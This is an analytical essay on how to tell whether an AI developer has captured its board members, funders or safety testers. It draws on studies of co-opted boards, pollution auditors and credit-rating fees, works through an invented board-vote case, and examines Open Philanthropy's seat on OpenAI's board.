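*The bright side of co‐opted boards* is more favorable, concluding that co-opted boards promote innovation because managers worry less about losing their jobs if a risky project fails. This is compatible with the original study, since a board that rarely punishes failure gives executives more freedom to take both good and bad risks. Stockholders may benefit on balance, but people who want an AI developer to be more cautious probably won't.

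The measure works poorly for a developer whose founder still runs it. Nearly every director will have joined after the chief executive took office, so the score will be close to 1 however they were chosen. Even a director whom a foundation put on the board over the chief executive's objections would count as co-opted. Coles and colleagues accept that chief executives have much less influence over directors nominated by rebel shareholders. A critic of an AI developer should therefore treat the score as a reason to find out who proposed each director.

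### Directors who already knew the chief executive

Fracassi and Tate (2012), in *External Networking and Internal Firm Governance*, studied ties that directors and chief executives had formed outside the company. They used biographies from 2,083 companies in the S&P 1500 between 2000 and 2007. They recorded a tie if the two people:

- currently served together at another company;
- had both worked for some other company in the past;
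- had attended the same school at the same time;
- were active in the same club, charity or similar organisation.

On average, 15 percent of directors had a tie to the chief executive. At Citi, the bank, the figure was 56 percent in 2001.

Powerful chief executives tended to get more directors they already knew. Fracassi and Tate measured power mainly by counting charter provisions that protect managers from shareholders. When this count was one standard deviation higher, newly appointed outside directors had 18 percent more ties to the chief executive than average. The pattern held even when the researchers counted only ties through clubs, charities and similar activities, where it is harder to judge how well someone would run a company. This weakens the harmless explanation that chief executives choose acquaintances they know would make good directors.

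To test whether directors' ties to the chief executive did any harm, Fracassi and Tate studied independent directors who died or retired at the company's mandatory age, because these departures were unrelated to how the business was doing. The departing director had a tie to the chief executive in 151 cases and none in 816.

They then compared changes in *Tobin's Q*, the market value of a company's assets divided by their book value. From the year before the departure to two years after it, the natural logarithm of Q rose by 0.093 when a connected director left and by 0.013 when an unconnected one did. The reported difference of 0.079 means Q rose about 8 percent more at the companies that lost a connected director. If ties made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about one time in 18 (p = 0.055), which narrowly misses the usual standard of one in 20.

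Nearly all of the improvement came from companies whose shareholders had weak rights. At those companies, the logarithm of Q rose by 0.136 after a connected director left, compared with a statistically insignificant 0.031 at the others. Friends on the board seem to do less damage when someone else can hold the chief executive to account.

The director departures are the weakest part of Fracassi and Tate's study. Only 17 of the 151 connected directors died in office, while the rest retired at an age the company could anticipate. Company value also began to rise the year before the departure. They reply that a sick director may have stopped attending earlier, and that a fiscal year can include months after the event. Both explanations are plausible, but a sudden rise when the director left would have been more convincing.

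Mergers offer a closer look at what friendly boards approve, because the chief executive often proposes a large merger and the board has to agree to it. Companies with many ties made bids that cost their own shareholders $473 million on average, $354 million more than other companies' bids. Ties also seem to protect chief executives who perform badly. IEDP's *Corporate Governance and the Old Boys' Network*, which summarises research by Dr Nguyen, reports that a connected chief executive was almost three times less likely to lose his job for the same poor performance.

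These studies measure losses to shareholders. A bad merger shows up in the share price within days, but no market price shows that a friendly board has accepted too little safety testing. Directors who don't challenge a friend about a merger probably won't challenge him about testing either, since both require an awkward conversation. But the 8 percent and the other figures here aren't estimates of how much safety a developer loses.

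### Auditors whom the audited company hires

Researchers can detect leniency directly in auditors who measure pollution, because the number an auditor reports is either right or wrong. Directors are harder to judge because they have many jobs, and people can disagree about whether they did them well.

Since 1996, a court in the Indian state of Gujarat had required factories with a high potential to pollute to submit a yearly audit. The private audit firms in the study visited three times a year, took samples and reported to the factory and the state's pollution regulator. The factory chose and paid its auditor, although the other rules looked strict. A firm could serve the same factory for only three years in a row, and the regulator could withdraw the certificate of any auditor who filed false reports.

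Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement. They took 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities, and chose about half at random for two years of new rules:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept that auditor.
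- A central fund paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees (about $900) per factory. Factories under the old system reported paying about 24,000, which was less than a proper audit cost.
- Engineering colleges went back without warning and repeated 20 percent of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

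The colleges later also retested some factories under the old system, without telling the auditors beforehand that they might. The table shows the share of readings for particles in boiler smoke that fell between 75 and 100 percent of the legal limit. An auditor inventing a reading would choose a number in this range to make a factory look compliant without attracting attention.

| | Auditors' readings | Independent retests |
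|---|---|---|
| Factory chose and paid the auditor | 73% | 19% |
| New rules | 39% | 14% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93 percent of factories met the limit for particles, but retests showed that 59 percent exceeded it. Across all the pollutants, auditors falsely reported compliance in 29 percent of readings. The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent. The factories then reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest ones improved most.

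Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, nine in the first year and 15 in the second. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's reports under the two systems and still found more truthful reporting under the new rules. So the improvement didn't come simply from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. This weakens the argument of a company or board that defends its overseer by describing her good character.

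Every factory in the treatment group got all four changes, so the trial can't show which mattered most. Duflo and colleagues think the changes depended on one another. Without retests, auditors paid a higher fee could still take secret payments, and retests would do less if factories could still choose auditors known to be lenient. They also have some evidence, though not from random assignment, that the accuracy bonus helped. Under the bonus, the best auditors earned 17,500 rupees more than the worst, whereas a director's fixed fee offers no such reward for honesty.

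The regulator could also punish factories. In the year before the study, about a tenth of them had lost their water or electricity at least once as a penalty, so they had reason to fear an honest report. An AI developer might ignore such a report if the board or funder who receives it does nothing. A smoke reading is also easier to check than a judgment about whether a model is safe, on which two careful testers could honestly disagree.

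The trial took place in one heavily industrial state, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the results may not hold in other sectors or countries. But few studies of private overseers combine random assignment, an independent check of the overseers' findings and a measured effect on the public. When an AI developer hires its own safety testers, the trial is a good reason to ask who chose them, who can dismiss them and whether anyone repeats their work.

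Duflo and colleagues call the old audit system corrupted, but they use the term "regulatory capture" for the possibility that industry had secured a legal limit loose enough for most factories to pass. They reject that possibility because the retests found so many factories over the limit. The private auditors had hidden these violations.

### Rating agencies and the source of their fees

Credit-rating agencies let researchers study the effect of who pays separately from the other changes made in Gujarat. An agency grades how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds, and it can charge either the investors who use the grade or the company that issues the bonds. Moody's began charging issuers in 1970, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) did the same in July 1974.

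*Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares Moody's and S&P's ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued from 1971 to 1978. S&P gave lower ratings while only Moody's charged issuers, but the difference disappeared after S&P began charging them too in 1974. If companies had simply become safer, both agencies should have raised their ratings, so the comparison with Moody's helps rule out that explanation.

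In an earlier summary of the work, Jiang and colleagues put the average increase at about 20 percent of a rating category, equivalent to S&P moving one bond in five up a full category. The increase lowered the interest rate on a bond by roughly a tenth of a percentage point, which saved the issuer about $51,000 a year in 1974. S&P raised its ratings only for bonds where it had more reason to please the issuer, such as those likely to bring higher fees.

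*The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) suggests that the increase in ratings may reflect better information rather than leniency bought by payment. A company that pays an agency may also share confidential information with it, which could justify a higher rating. The study found that more optimistic ratings from issuer-paid agencies predicted higher profits later. After the change to issuer payment, these agencies also became more accurate and faster at predicting defaults relative to agencies that investors paid.

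If S&P had merely become lenient, its ratings should have become worse at predicting default. The 2014 study therefore seriously challenges that explanation, and the increase in ratings alone can't show whether it is right. Similarly, an overseer who becomes friendlier to an AI developer may have become lenient or may have learned something reassuring. To tell which, outsiders would need to know whose warnings later came true.

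More recent comparisons don't favour either issuer-paid or investor-paid ratings. *Are investor‐paid credit ratings superior?* (Qin and Zhou, 2025) compared three issuer-paid agencies with Egan-Jones, which charges investors. S&P's ratings were stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones's, while Fitch's were less strict and no more accurate.

Investors have their own reasons to want a particular rating. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) reports preliminary evidence that ratings lean towards the position of the client who pays for them, though the bias was smaller when the rated company had more sophisticated investors. Changing who pays therefore replaces one bias with another unless the new payer wants an accurate assessment.

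A company that can choose among several rating agencies may not need to influence any of them. *Do Bond Issuers Shop for Favorable Credit Ratings?* shows that agencies already inclined to rate a company generously are more likely to rate its new bonds. The pattern is strongest for bonds with only one rating. Companies also often delay less favourable ratings until after they have sold the bond. These bonds default more often than their ratings suggest, and investors partly protect themselves by demanding higher interest.

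Developers could shop for safety evaluators in the same way. Suppose five firms can test a model, and one has honestly adopted a more relaxed standard than the others. A developer that hires that firm gets a lenient report without pressuring anyone. An investigation of the firm's staff would find no favours or threats. The evidence would be in the developer's records of which firms it considered and why it rejected the other four.

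### Why funders are different

A company pays the directors and auditors who check it, whereas a funder gives money to the developer it oversees. If anything, a grant should make the developer keen to please the funder, so the grant itself can't work as a bribe to the funder. Anyone who claims that a developer captured its funder has to explain what the funder got or was afraid of losing.

A funder could lose its independence because it relies on the developer for access. Suppose a foundation gives $10 million to a developer that is raising $1 billion. If the foundation refuses to renew the grant, the developer loses about 1 percent of its funding. But unless the grant agreement forbids it, the developer can stop answering the foundation's questions and showing it unreleased research. The foundation may therefore keep its criticism mild to stay informed.

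Reputation can have a similar effect, as Hoffman's argument about public backing implies. A foundation may also have persuaded other donors to give to the developer, and would have to admit to them that it was wrong. This pressure exists even if the developer does nothing, but the developer can add to it by advertising the foundation's support.

Past commitment can affect a funder's judgment even if the public has never heard of the grant. A grant officer who spent months arguing for the first payment may later have to recommend whether to make a second. If she finds that the developer ignored the foundation's advice, she has to admit that her own plan failed. A foundation can reduce this problem fairly easily by giving the renewal decision to someone who had no part in the original grant.

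Even when a foundation funds an AI developer, money can still flow in the usual direction, from the developer to the people overseeing it. A grant officer at the foundation may hope to work for the developer one day, or may live with someone who already does. The two organisations' accounts would show only the grant, so a critic would have to look at employment histories and disclosures of personal ties. The critic could learn from these who had a reason to be lenient, but not whether they were lenient.

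Venture investors own shares in the company they fund, so they profit if it succeeds. An investor who discovers a safety problem may want the developer to fix it, because an accident could destroy the company, but may also prefer that nobody outside hears about it.

The closest evidence on shareholdings concerns Moody's. In *Large Shareholders and Credit Ratings*, Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou (2015) compared its ratings with S&P's from 2001 to 2010, when Berkshire Hathaway and Davis Selected Advisors together owned about 23.5 percent of Moody's. Moody's gave more favourable ratings than S&P to companies in which those two shareholders had important investments. The difference grew with the size of the investment and how long the shareholders had held it, and neither company characteristics nor better information at Moody's explained it. An AI safety evaluator would be in a similar position if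 its main backer also owned a large stake in the developer it was testing.

There is little direct evidence on funders as overseers. None of the studies described here examined a foundation overseeing a company it supported, or compared strict and lenient venture investors. Fracassi and Tate cite work on venture capital as evidence that personal networks can help investors by carrying information. The claim that access, reputation, past commitment or shared staff can influence funders therefore rests on reasoning and on findings about other kinds of overseer.

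A foundation's own records would be the best place to check whether it has lost its independence from a developer it funds. They might show what the foundation expected the developer to do, which questions it planned to ask before renewing the grant, and whether it asked them.

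## Telling capture from conflict of interest, weakness and honest agreement

Before searching a foundation's files or a board's minutes, a critic has to decide what would count as evidence of capture. Carpenter and Moss wrote their three standards of proof for government regulation, but they need only small changes to fit a private overseer. Someone who claims that a developer captured its overseer should:

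- state the benchmark, meaning the task the overseer accepted, and say where the overseer accepted it;
- show that the overseer repeatedly departed from that task in the developer's favour;
- show that the developer acted to influence the overseer, and that this plausibly caused an appreciable part of the departure.

Carpenter suggests in a ProMarket article that the benchmark for government agencies could be what Congress intended when it passed the law. For a board member or funder, the equivalent is a charter, a board resolution or the published terms of a grant.

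The law professor Cary Coglianese, in The Regulatory Review's *The Elusiveness of Regulatory Capture*, finds no accepted answer to how many departures are enough to show capture, or whether one slightly weakened rule or one skipped inspection would do. Because a board makes few big decisions, a critic should report how many chances the overseer had to check the developer and how many she let pass, including small ones such as the chance to ask for the test results.

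Causation is the hardest part of capture to show. Coglianese points out that outsiders can observe lobbying but not influence, because influence means the regulator would otherwise have acted differently. The most useful comparisons are between an overseer's conduct before and after the developer did her a favour, or between her conduct and that of someone who saw the same information but got no favour.

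### Six other explanations

An overseer may have a conflict of interest that never affects her decisions. A Delaware case about the software company Oracle shows that a tie proves little by itself. Stockholders accused four directors, including the chief executive, Lawrence Ellison, of selling shares in January 2001 while knowing the company would miss its forecast. Oracle asked two newer directors, both Stanford professors, to decide whether it should pursue the claims. The professors and their lawyers interviewed 70 witnesses and concluded in a 1,110-page report that Oracle should not pursue them.

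However, one of the accused directors also taught at Stanford, another had directed millions of dollars in donations to it, and Ellison had been considering a $170 million gift for a scholarship programme there. Strine (2003), in *In re Oracle Corp. Derivative Litigation*, refused to end the lawsuit because these and other facts gave him "a reasonable doubt" about the professors' impartiality. He did not find that they had favoured anyone. A critic who shows that a director has similar ties to an AI developer has likewise shown only a conflict of interest.

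To go further, the critic needs evidence about conduct. Strine contrasted the professors with the chairman of a similar committee at HealthSouth, who had cleared the company's chief executive in a press release before the committee investigated. If a director with a tie to the developer stays out of the votes it could affect, or remains as strict as she was before it began, the conflict probably hasn't influenced her. Capture becomes more plausible if she becomes more lenient when the tie begins and strict again when it ends. A developer can't have arranged a friendship that began years before the director took on her duty, though it may have supported her appointment because of the friendship.

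When executives influence who sits on a board, the board can become lenient without any director changing her mind. Suppose a board of seven used to vote 5–2 to delay risky releases and now votes 5–2 to approve them. If the chief executive's nominees replaced three strict directors, board co-option explains the whole change. A critic can test this by tracking each director's votes. Newcomers who were lenient from their first meeting point to co-option, while long-serving directors who changed their votes point to capture. The two overlap if the executives chose the newcomers to weaken oversight of the company.

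Under Delaware's rules on conflicted business deals, as Counsel Stack reproduces them, a director's nomination by someone with an interest in a deal "shall not, of itself, be evidence" that the director is biased. That caution is sensible here too, because executives sometimes nominate people who stand up to them.

Some overseers are lenient because they always held lenient views. If a director wrote two years before her appointment that outside testing of AI models was a waste of time, the developer had no need to win her over. Her old articles and her votes on other boards are the best evidence of her earlier views. If a foundation read those articles before appointing her, it is responsible for the leniency that followed. Vague statements prove little, since most people in the field have at some point praised both caution and speed.

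An overseer who is too weak to act usually leaves evidence of trying, such as lost votes, recorded objections and refused requests for information. A lack of expertise is harder to spot. Moss and Carpenter describe work by the political scientist Nolan McCarty on complex industries such as finance, where regulators depend on companies for specialised information. Even a regulator who wants only to serve the public may then favour the industry. Moss and Carpenter warn that a casual observer may struggle to tell this from a secret bargain.

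A board can test for weakness fairly cheaply by giving the director what she lacks, such as an independent engineer to explain the test results. A director who only lacked expertise will probably use the engineer. If she finds reasons not to, she is more likely to be unwilling to check the company.

Honest persuasion can look even more like capture. Carpenter (2004), in *Protection without Capture*, modelled a regulator that approves medicines, has no favourites and learns about each product as test results arrive. The harm it has observed by time t is

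X(t) = μt + σz(t),

where μ is the product's true danger, z(t) is random noise and σ is the size of that noise. The regulator sees X(t) but not μ. Waiting gives it more information, but annoys patients and delays a product that may be good. It therefore approves the product once the benefit of doing so outweighs both the expected damage to its reputation and the value of learning more.

The regulator knows more about a company that has submitted many products, so it has less to learn by waiting. In the model, such a company can expect quicker approvals even if its safety reputation is below the industry average. An outsider who saw only the approval times might conclude that large companies had captured the regulator. Carpenter argues that much of the usual evidence for capture is "observationally equivalent" to evidence for other explanations, meaning that capture and those explanations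 would produce the same observations.

A director who has examined five of a developer's models may have good reason to spend less time on the sixth. If she was honestly persuaded, she should be able to name the evidence that persuaded her, and people without ties to the developer should find it at least a reasonable basis for her view. She should also become stricter when the evidence gets worse. Sometimes no persuasion is necessary because, as Carpenter notes in *Detecting and Measuring Capture* (2014), what the industry wants may also be what the public needs.

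Finally, the overseer may be bad at the job. Coglianese lists laziness, shortsightedness and incompetence among the ordinary causes of bad regulation. A captured director's mistakes mostly favour the developer, but a careless director will also miss mistakes that hurt it, such as an overpriced contract for computer chips, and she is probably careless on other boards too. Dishonesty doesn't prove capture either. A director can breach her duty without the company's influence, for example by secretly trading on its bad news.

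### An invented case

Suppose a foundation puts a director named Ruth Amsel on the seven-member board of an AI developer on March 1, 2022. Under its published safety policy, the company may not release a model before outside testers have finished, unless a majority of the board grants an exception in an emergency. Amsel publicly agrees to hold the company to this policy. The executives then ask for five exceptions, none in an emergency.

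| Date | Event | Board's vote | Amsel's vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 14, 2022 | Executives request an exception | Refused, 4–3 | Against |
| November 8, 2022 | Executives request an exception | Refused, 4–3 | Against |
| February 10, 2023 | Company hires Amsel's consulting firm for $300,000 a year | None | None |
| May 16, 2023 | Executives request an exception | Granted, 4–3 | For |
| September 12, 2023 | Executives request an exception | Granted, 4–3 | For |
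| February 6, 2024 | Executives request an exception | Granted, 4–3 | For |

Amsel is the overseer, the policy is the benchmark, and the public, which the policy exists to protect, is the beneficiary. Amsel followed the policy in both votes before the contract and departed from it in all three afterwards. The company acted by hiring her firm, and the timing is consistent with capture.

On these facts, capture best explains the change in Amsel's votes, though a critic can't yet prove that the contract caused it. She wasn't too weak to block the requests, because the other six directors split 3–3 every time and her vote decided the result. If she had abstained because of the contract, the last three requests would have failed for lack of a majority. She refused two requests, so she didn't hold lenient views from the start. Co-option can't explain the change because nobody joined or left the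 board, and carelessness doesn't explain why she changed only after the contract.

In a variation of this case, the outside testers wrote to every director on April 3, 2023, that the last stage of their tests had found nothing in 40 earlier models and that the company could safely skip it for minor updates. All three later releases were minor updates.

Amsel's votes don't help us tell capture from honest persuasion, because she would probably have voted the same way in either case. The letter is more useful, because it is more likely to exist if she was honestly persuaded. Suppose we had thought capture twice as likely as honest persuasion, and that we would expect to find such a letter in 60 percent of cases of honest persuasion but only 10 percent of cases of capture. Multiplying the 2 to 1 odds of capture by 10/60 gives 1 to 3, so honest persuasion is now three times as likely as capture.

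These percentages are guesses, but they show what the argument depends on. If the chief executive had drafted the letter and persuaded the testers to sign it, we might expect to find such a letter in 50 percent of cases of capture. The odds would then be 2 × 50/60, or 5 to 3 in favour of capture, close to the 2 to 1 we started with. Amsel's later conduct could also change the conclusion. If the contract ended and she went back to refusing exceptions for minor updates, the testers' letter would no longer explain her votes very well.

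Even if the letter did persuade her, Amsel should have asked the board to change the policy openly, because it allowed exceptions only in emergencies. She should also have stayed out of the votes while the company was paying her firm. A critic could accuse her of breaching her duty and mishandling a conflict of interest without proving capture.

### Common mistakes in judging a claim of capture

The easiest mistake is to infer capture from motive. Carpenter and Moss compare this to convicting a murdered man's son because neighbours had heard the two arguing. Amsel's contract is a good reason to examine her votes, but it would be just as good a reason if she had kept refusing every request, so it doesn't by itself show capture.

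Critics also infer capture from the fact that the developer benefited, as Stigler did with industry, although an industry can benefit by coincidence or from a regulator's mistakes. It can even be unclear whether the industry benefited. Coglianese imagines companies that persuade a regulator to impose rules costing them billions of dollars instead of tens of billions. They are better off than they would have been without lobbying, but they still have to pay billions.

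Compromises on a board are ambiguous in the same way. Suppose a director wants to delay a model for six months and settles for two. A critic can make her look weak by pointing out that she gave up four months, or firm by pointing out that without oversight there would have been no delay. The benchmark should be the task she was given. If that was to make sure that the testers finished, we need to know whether they finished in two months.

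A third mistake is to assume that a board has given in because it rarely dissents. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach, in *What Do Boards Really Do?*, studied the minutes of 11 Israeli companies in which the government held a large stake. The boards voted unanimously in all but 3.3 percent of cases, and disagreed with the chief executive just as rarely. But in 63 percent of meetings they asked for more information, took an initiative or declined to vote as the chief executive wanted.

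We can use these figures to estimate roughly how significant a board's silence is. Suppose a similar board considers 30 matters in a year, each independent of the others. The chance of a year without a split vote is 0.967³⁰, or about 37 percent, so a lack of recorded dissent means very little. The boards asked for more information or an update on 8 percent of matters. The chance of a year without any such request is 0.92³⁰, or about 8 percent, so a lack of requests is more worrying than a lack of split votes.

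Outsiders may also miss a board's most forceful actions. The minutes showed that boards had clearly forced out two of the four chief executives who left companies in the sample, which nobody could have known from public information. The sample is small, and boards elsewhere may behave differently, although Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach report that directors of mostly American companies have described similar behaviour in interviews.

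### Does secrecy justify a lower standard of proof?

Demanding proof of capture can reward secretive developers, since the evidence is usually in records that outsiders can't see. According to *New Day, New Rules* (Micheletti, Parker and Rosenello, 2026), the records that Delaware stockholders can inspect include the questionnaires directors fill in about their independence, but to get emails a stockholder must prove a "compelling need" with "clear and convincing evidence". Emails are more likely than minutes to show why a director voted a certain way. The general public has no right under this law to see any of these records.

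Delaware applies different standards to different questions. Directors of listed companies who meet the stock exchange's criteria for independence now have a strong legal presumption that they are disinterested in deals they aren't party to. Micheletti and colleagues explain that a challenger needs "substantial and particularized facts" to overcome it. In the Oracle case, by contrast, the two professors had to prove their own independence because they wanted the court to end a lawsuit. The H2O casebook page *In re Oracle Corp. Derivative Litigation* notes that facts that might not trouble a court at an earlier stage look different once the burden of proof has shifted.

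Strine needed only a reasonable doubt because the consequence was mild. He let the lawsuit continue without finding that anyone had done wrong. The same approach makes sense for AI developers. If a director has a close tie to the developer and the records are closed, that justifies asking for an independent investigation or giving less weight to her assurance that a model is safe. It doesn't justify claiming that the developer captured her, because that is an accusation about what she did.

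A director usually can't publish board papers, even if they would clear her, but the company can. If the company refuses to release even the votes on its safety policy, outsiders have a reason to trust its claims less. They can't conclude much about the director, because companies with independent boards also keep their minutes private.

An investigator with access to the emails would help more than a lower standard of proof. In his ProMarket article, Carpenter says that courts are poorly suited to judging capture, and he sees promise in government inspectors general, who have the power to trace an industry's influence. A private board could hire an outside investigator and promise in advance to publish the findings, but the people under investigation should not choose the investigator. At Oracle, two of the accused directors had recruited the professors to the board.

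### Matching the remedy to the diagnosis

Each diagnosis calls for a different remedy, and the remedies have drawbacks of their own.

| Diagnosis | Remedy to try first | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Unrealised conflict of interest | Disclosure, and recusal from affected votes | If the only safety expert keeps sitting out, nobody does her job |
| Board co-option | Let people outside management appoint some directors | The outsiders may have aims of their own |
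| Overseer too weak | More votes, expert staff or rights to information | The developer may have to agree to these |
| Overseer chosen because it already agreed | Disclosure of candidates' views, and a different appointment next time | The funder may have wanted a lenient overseer |
| Honest persuasion | Disclosure of the reasons, and a later check on whether they held up | Some of the evidence may have to stay secret |
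| Ordinary breach of duty | Replacement, or legal action in serious cases | A careless appointer may choose another careless director |
| Capture | Independent pay and outside appointment, usually with replacement | The developer can start again with the new overseer |

The Center for Progressive Reform makes a similar distinction for government agencies. For what it calls the old kind of capture, it lists transparency, conflict-of-interest rules and limits on moving between agency and industry as remedies. For "new capture", which affects agencies with too little money and too many procedures, it recommends larger budgets and fewer procedural burdens. Much of new capture is what we have been calling weakness. A developer could adopt excellent conflict-of-interest rules and still have a safety director with no staff.

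Splitting oversight between several people can also help or harm, depending on which problem the regulators have. Moss and Carpenter cite a theory by Jean-Jacques Laffont and David Martimort that dividing information among regulators makes secret deals more expensive. But if the regulators lack expertise, dividing the information may leave each more dependent on the industry. Two safety directors who each receive half of the test results would be harder to win over than one, but perhaps neither would understand the model.

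The remedy also depends on how far the capture has spread. *Anatomy of agency capture* (Rex, 2020) classifies cases partly by how much of the agency, and which elected officials, the industry has captured. If a developer has captured one director, the rest of the board can push to replace her. If it has captured a majority, the board can't be trusted to choose the replacements, so shareholders, a trust or a public official with power over the company has to step in.

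When it is unclear whether an overseer is captured, it is best to start with remedies that do little harm if she is honest. Independent pay and a second opinion on her decisions would restrain a captured director and protect the reputation of an honest one. Replacing her needs stronger evidence, because executives who dislike a strict director could use a loose accusation of capture as an excuse to remove her.

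## Worked case: Open Philanthropy's seat on OpenAI's board

Holden Karnofsky sat on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021. Outsiders have no record of how he voted, which makes his case harder to analyse than that of Ruth Amsel, who is invented. They do have Open Philanthropy's account of the grant that came with the seat, OpenAI's tax returns, and years of argument among people who mostly weren't at the board's meetings.

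### What the grant was for

Open Philanthropy published its account in March 2017. OpenAI had asked about money for safety research. Open Philanthropy instead proposed general support of $10 million a year for three years and the board seat for Karnofsky, its executive director.

The partnership mattered more to Open Philanthropy than the money. It wrote that the case for the grant "hinges on the benefits we anticipate from our partnership". It wanted to be close to one of the few organisations with top researchers that were trying to build transformative AI, and it thought OpenAI and DeepMind fitted that description best. If such AI arrived within about 20 years, Open Philanthropy expected OpenAI to have far more influence on the outcome than groups that worked only on reducing risk.

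Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week and to argue for alignment research (making AI systems do what people intend) where there was promising work to do, intensive analysis of future policy problems, and high-quality basic research. This sounds more like an adviser's job than an inspector's. He hadn't promised to block anything, and OpenAI had little need for a safety overseer to encourage basic research.

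Open Philanthropy also planned to ask in its later reviews, among other questions, whether the partnership had led to "concrete differences in OpenAI's activities and/or changes in our thinking". Under that wording, the partnership could have counted as productive if OpenAI had changed nothing and Open Philanthropy had adopted OpenAI's views. The questions for renewal were stricter. Open Philanthropy would ask whether OpenAI was a significant force for reducing AI risk, or whether Open Philanthropy's involvement was tangibly helping it become one.

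When OpenAI launched in 2015, it stressed distributing AI widely, while Open Philanthropy thought some breakthroughs might have to stay secret to prevent accidents or misuse. By 2017 Open Philanthropy knew of no clear disagreement and called OpenAI's leaders "highly value-aligned with us", though it expected they might disagree again.

Open Philanthropy disclosed several personal ties at the end of its page on the grant. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both researchers at OpenAI, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky. Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister, Daniela. Open Philanthropy thought the informal relationships between the two staffs were an advantage because they would help the organisations communicate.

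They also created a problem that the disclosure didn't address. Open Philanthropy had based its high opinion of OpenAI's position in the field "in large part on the views of our technical advisors", and at least two of its advisers worked for OpenAI. It didn't name the advisers it had relied on, so they may not have been the ones who worked there. Karnofsky's own conflict was harder to manage, because he could hardly recuse himself from a deal whose main feature was his seat on the board.

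OpenAI's staff reviewed the page before Open Philanthropy published it. They may only have corrected facts, which would be sensible, but readers shouldn't treat the page's praise of OpenAI as an independent assessment.

### The order of events

The dates come from sources of uneven quality. *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board* (Loeber) reconstructs the board's membership from archived web pages and OpenAI's tax returns. ProPublica's *Openai Inc* reproduces figures and job titles from the tax returns. Anthropic confirmed Karnofsky's latest job to Mathews and Goldman (2025), who reported it in *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei's husband*. The wedding date comes from *Holden Karnofsky*, a copy of a Wikipedia article on Kris Yotam's wiki. Hetzner (2024) reported when Helen Toner, Karnofsky's apparent successor, left the board. The dates of the vice-president posts matter most but have the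 weakest evidence, since they come from a forum commenter who read them off LinkedIn profiles.

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| March 2017 | Open Philanthropy announces the grant and Karnofsky's seat, and discloses his ties | Open Philanthropy |
| August 2017 | Karnofsky marries Daniela Amodei | Kris Yotam's wiki |
| 2018 | Daniela Amodei joins OpenAI as a vice president | Forum commenter, from LinkedIn |
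| 2018 | OpenAI lists Dario Amodei as a research director | ProPublica |
| 2019 | Dario Amodei becomes a vice president | Forum commenter, from LinkedIn |
| Early 2020 | The three years of the grant end | Calculated from the announcement |
| 2020 | Daniela Amodei moves to a more senior post | Forum commenter, from LinkedIn |
| Late 2020 | Both Amodeis leave OpenAI to found Anthropic | Mathews and Goldman |
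| September 8, 2021 | Toner, who used to work at Open Philanthropy, joins the board | Loeber |
| Autumn 2021 | Karnofsky leaves the board | Loeber |
| Late 2023 | Toner resigns | Hetzner |
| January 2025 | Karnofsky joins Anthropic | Mathews and Goldman |

If these dates are right, Daniela Amodei was Karnofsky's fiancée when he got the seat but his wife when OpenAI made her a vice president. That makes the conflict of interest more serious than Ofer's phrase "then-fiancée" suggests, because spouses usually share the benefit of a salary. Karnofsky has also disclosed a financial interest in both OpenAI and Anthropic through her. OpenAI reported paying him nothing in any year he was a director.

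We don't know exactly when Karnofsky joined the board. OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017), which California's attorney general received on August 28 that year, was supposed to name every director but doesn't name him. Either he took up the seat months after the announcement or the form was out of date.

His departure is just as hard to date. OpenAI didn't announce it, but replaced his name with Toner's on its website between October and November 2021. According to Loeber, he cited a potential conflict of interest because his wife was helping to start Anthropic. She had left OpenAI in late 2020, so he seems to have remained a director for most of a year while she built a competitor. During those months, his family's interests would have given him a reason to favor Anthropic over OpenAI.

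Loeber infers that Karnofsky chose Toner to replace him, since she had worked for him and the seat appeared to be permanent. A reader of the timeline objected that the deal had covered only three years, so Karnofsky could have nominated her but not forced the board to take her. The bylaws that OpenAI filed with its registration form support this objection, because they had the sitting directors elect all directors every year and let them remove any director with or without cause. Whatever Open Philanthropy had negotiated, Karnofsky needed other directors' votes, and from early 2020 he no longer had the leverage of a current grant.

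### How much the money mattered

Karnofsky has said that the grant was a small fraction of OpenAI's funding. Whether that is right depends on what we divide it by.

OpenAI's founders and backers had pledged about $1 billion. Measured against that, the grant was

$30 million ÷ $1,000 million = 3 percent.

But a pledge isn't money in the bank. In its tax returns OpenAI reported contributions of $13.8 million in 2016, $33.2 million in 2017, $49.9 million in 2018 and $33.6 million in 2019, about $130.5 million altogether. Measured against those,

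$30 million ÷ $130.5 million ≈ 23 percent.

Elon Musk was OpenAI's largest backer in 2017. He testified that he gave roughly $38 million in donations and rent payments, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Open Philanthropy's grant was nearly four-fifths of that amount.

The four-year total is more reliable than any single year's figure because donations didn't always arrive in the year they were pledged. OpenAI explained in Schedule O, an attachment to its 2018 tax return, that an unnamed donor had pledged $20 million in 2017 and paid it in 2018. If Open Philanthropy's first $10 million did arrive in 2017, it covered about 35 percent of the $28.7 million OpenAI spent that year. Without it, OpenAI would have had to find the money elsewhere, since it ended the year with only $7.1 million in net assets.

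A threat not to renew the grant would hardly have mattered at 3 percent, but at 23 percent it would have been worth taking seriously until OpenAI found another source of money, which it soon did. According to OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax*, by 2020 the nonprofit controlled a "capped-profit" company, which limits investors' returns, and used it to raise money for computing and staff. Donations to the nonprofit fell to $2.7 million in 2020 and $3,066 in 2021. By the time Karnofsky left, a donor had practically no financial influence over OpenAI.

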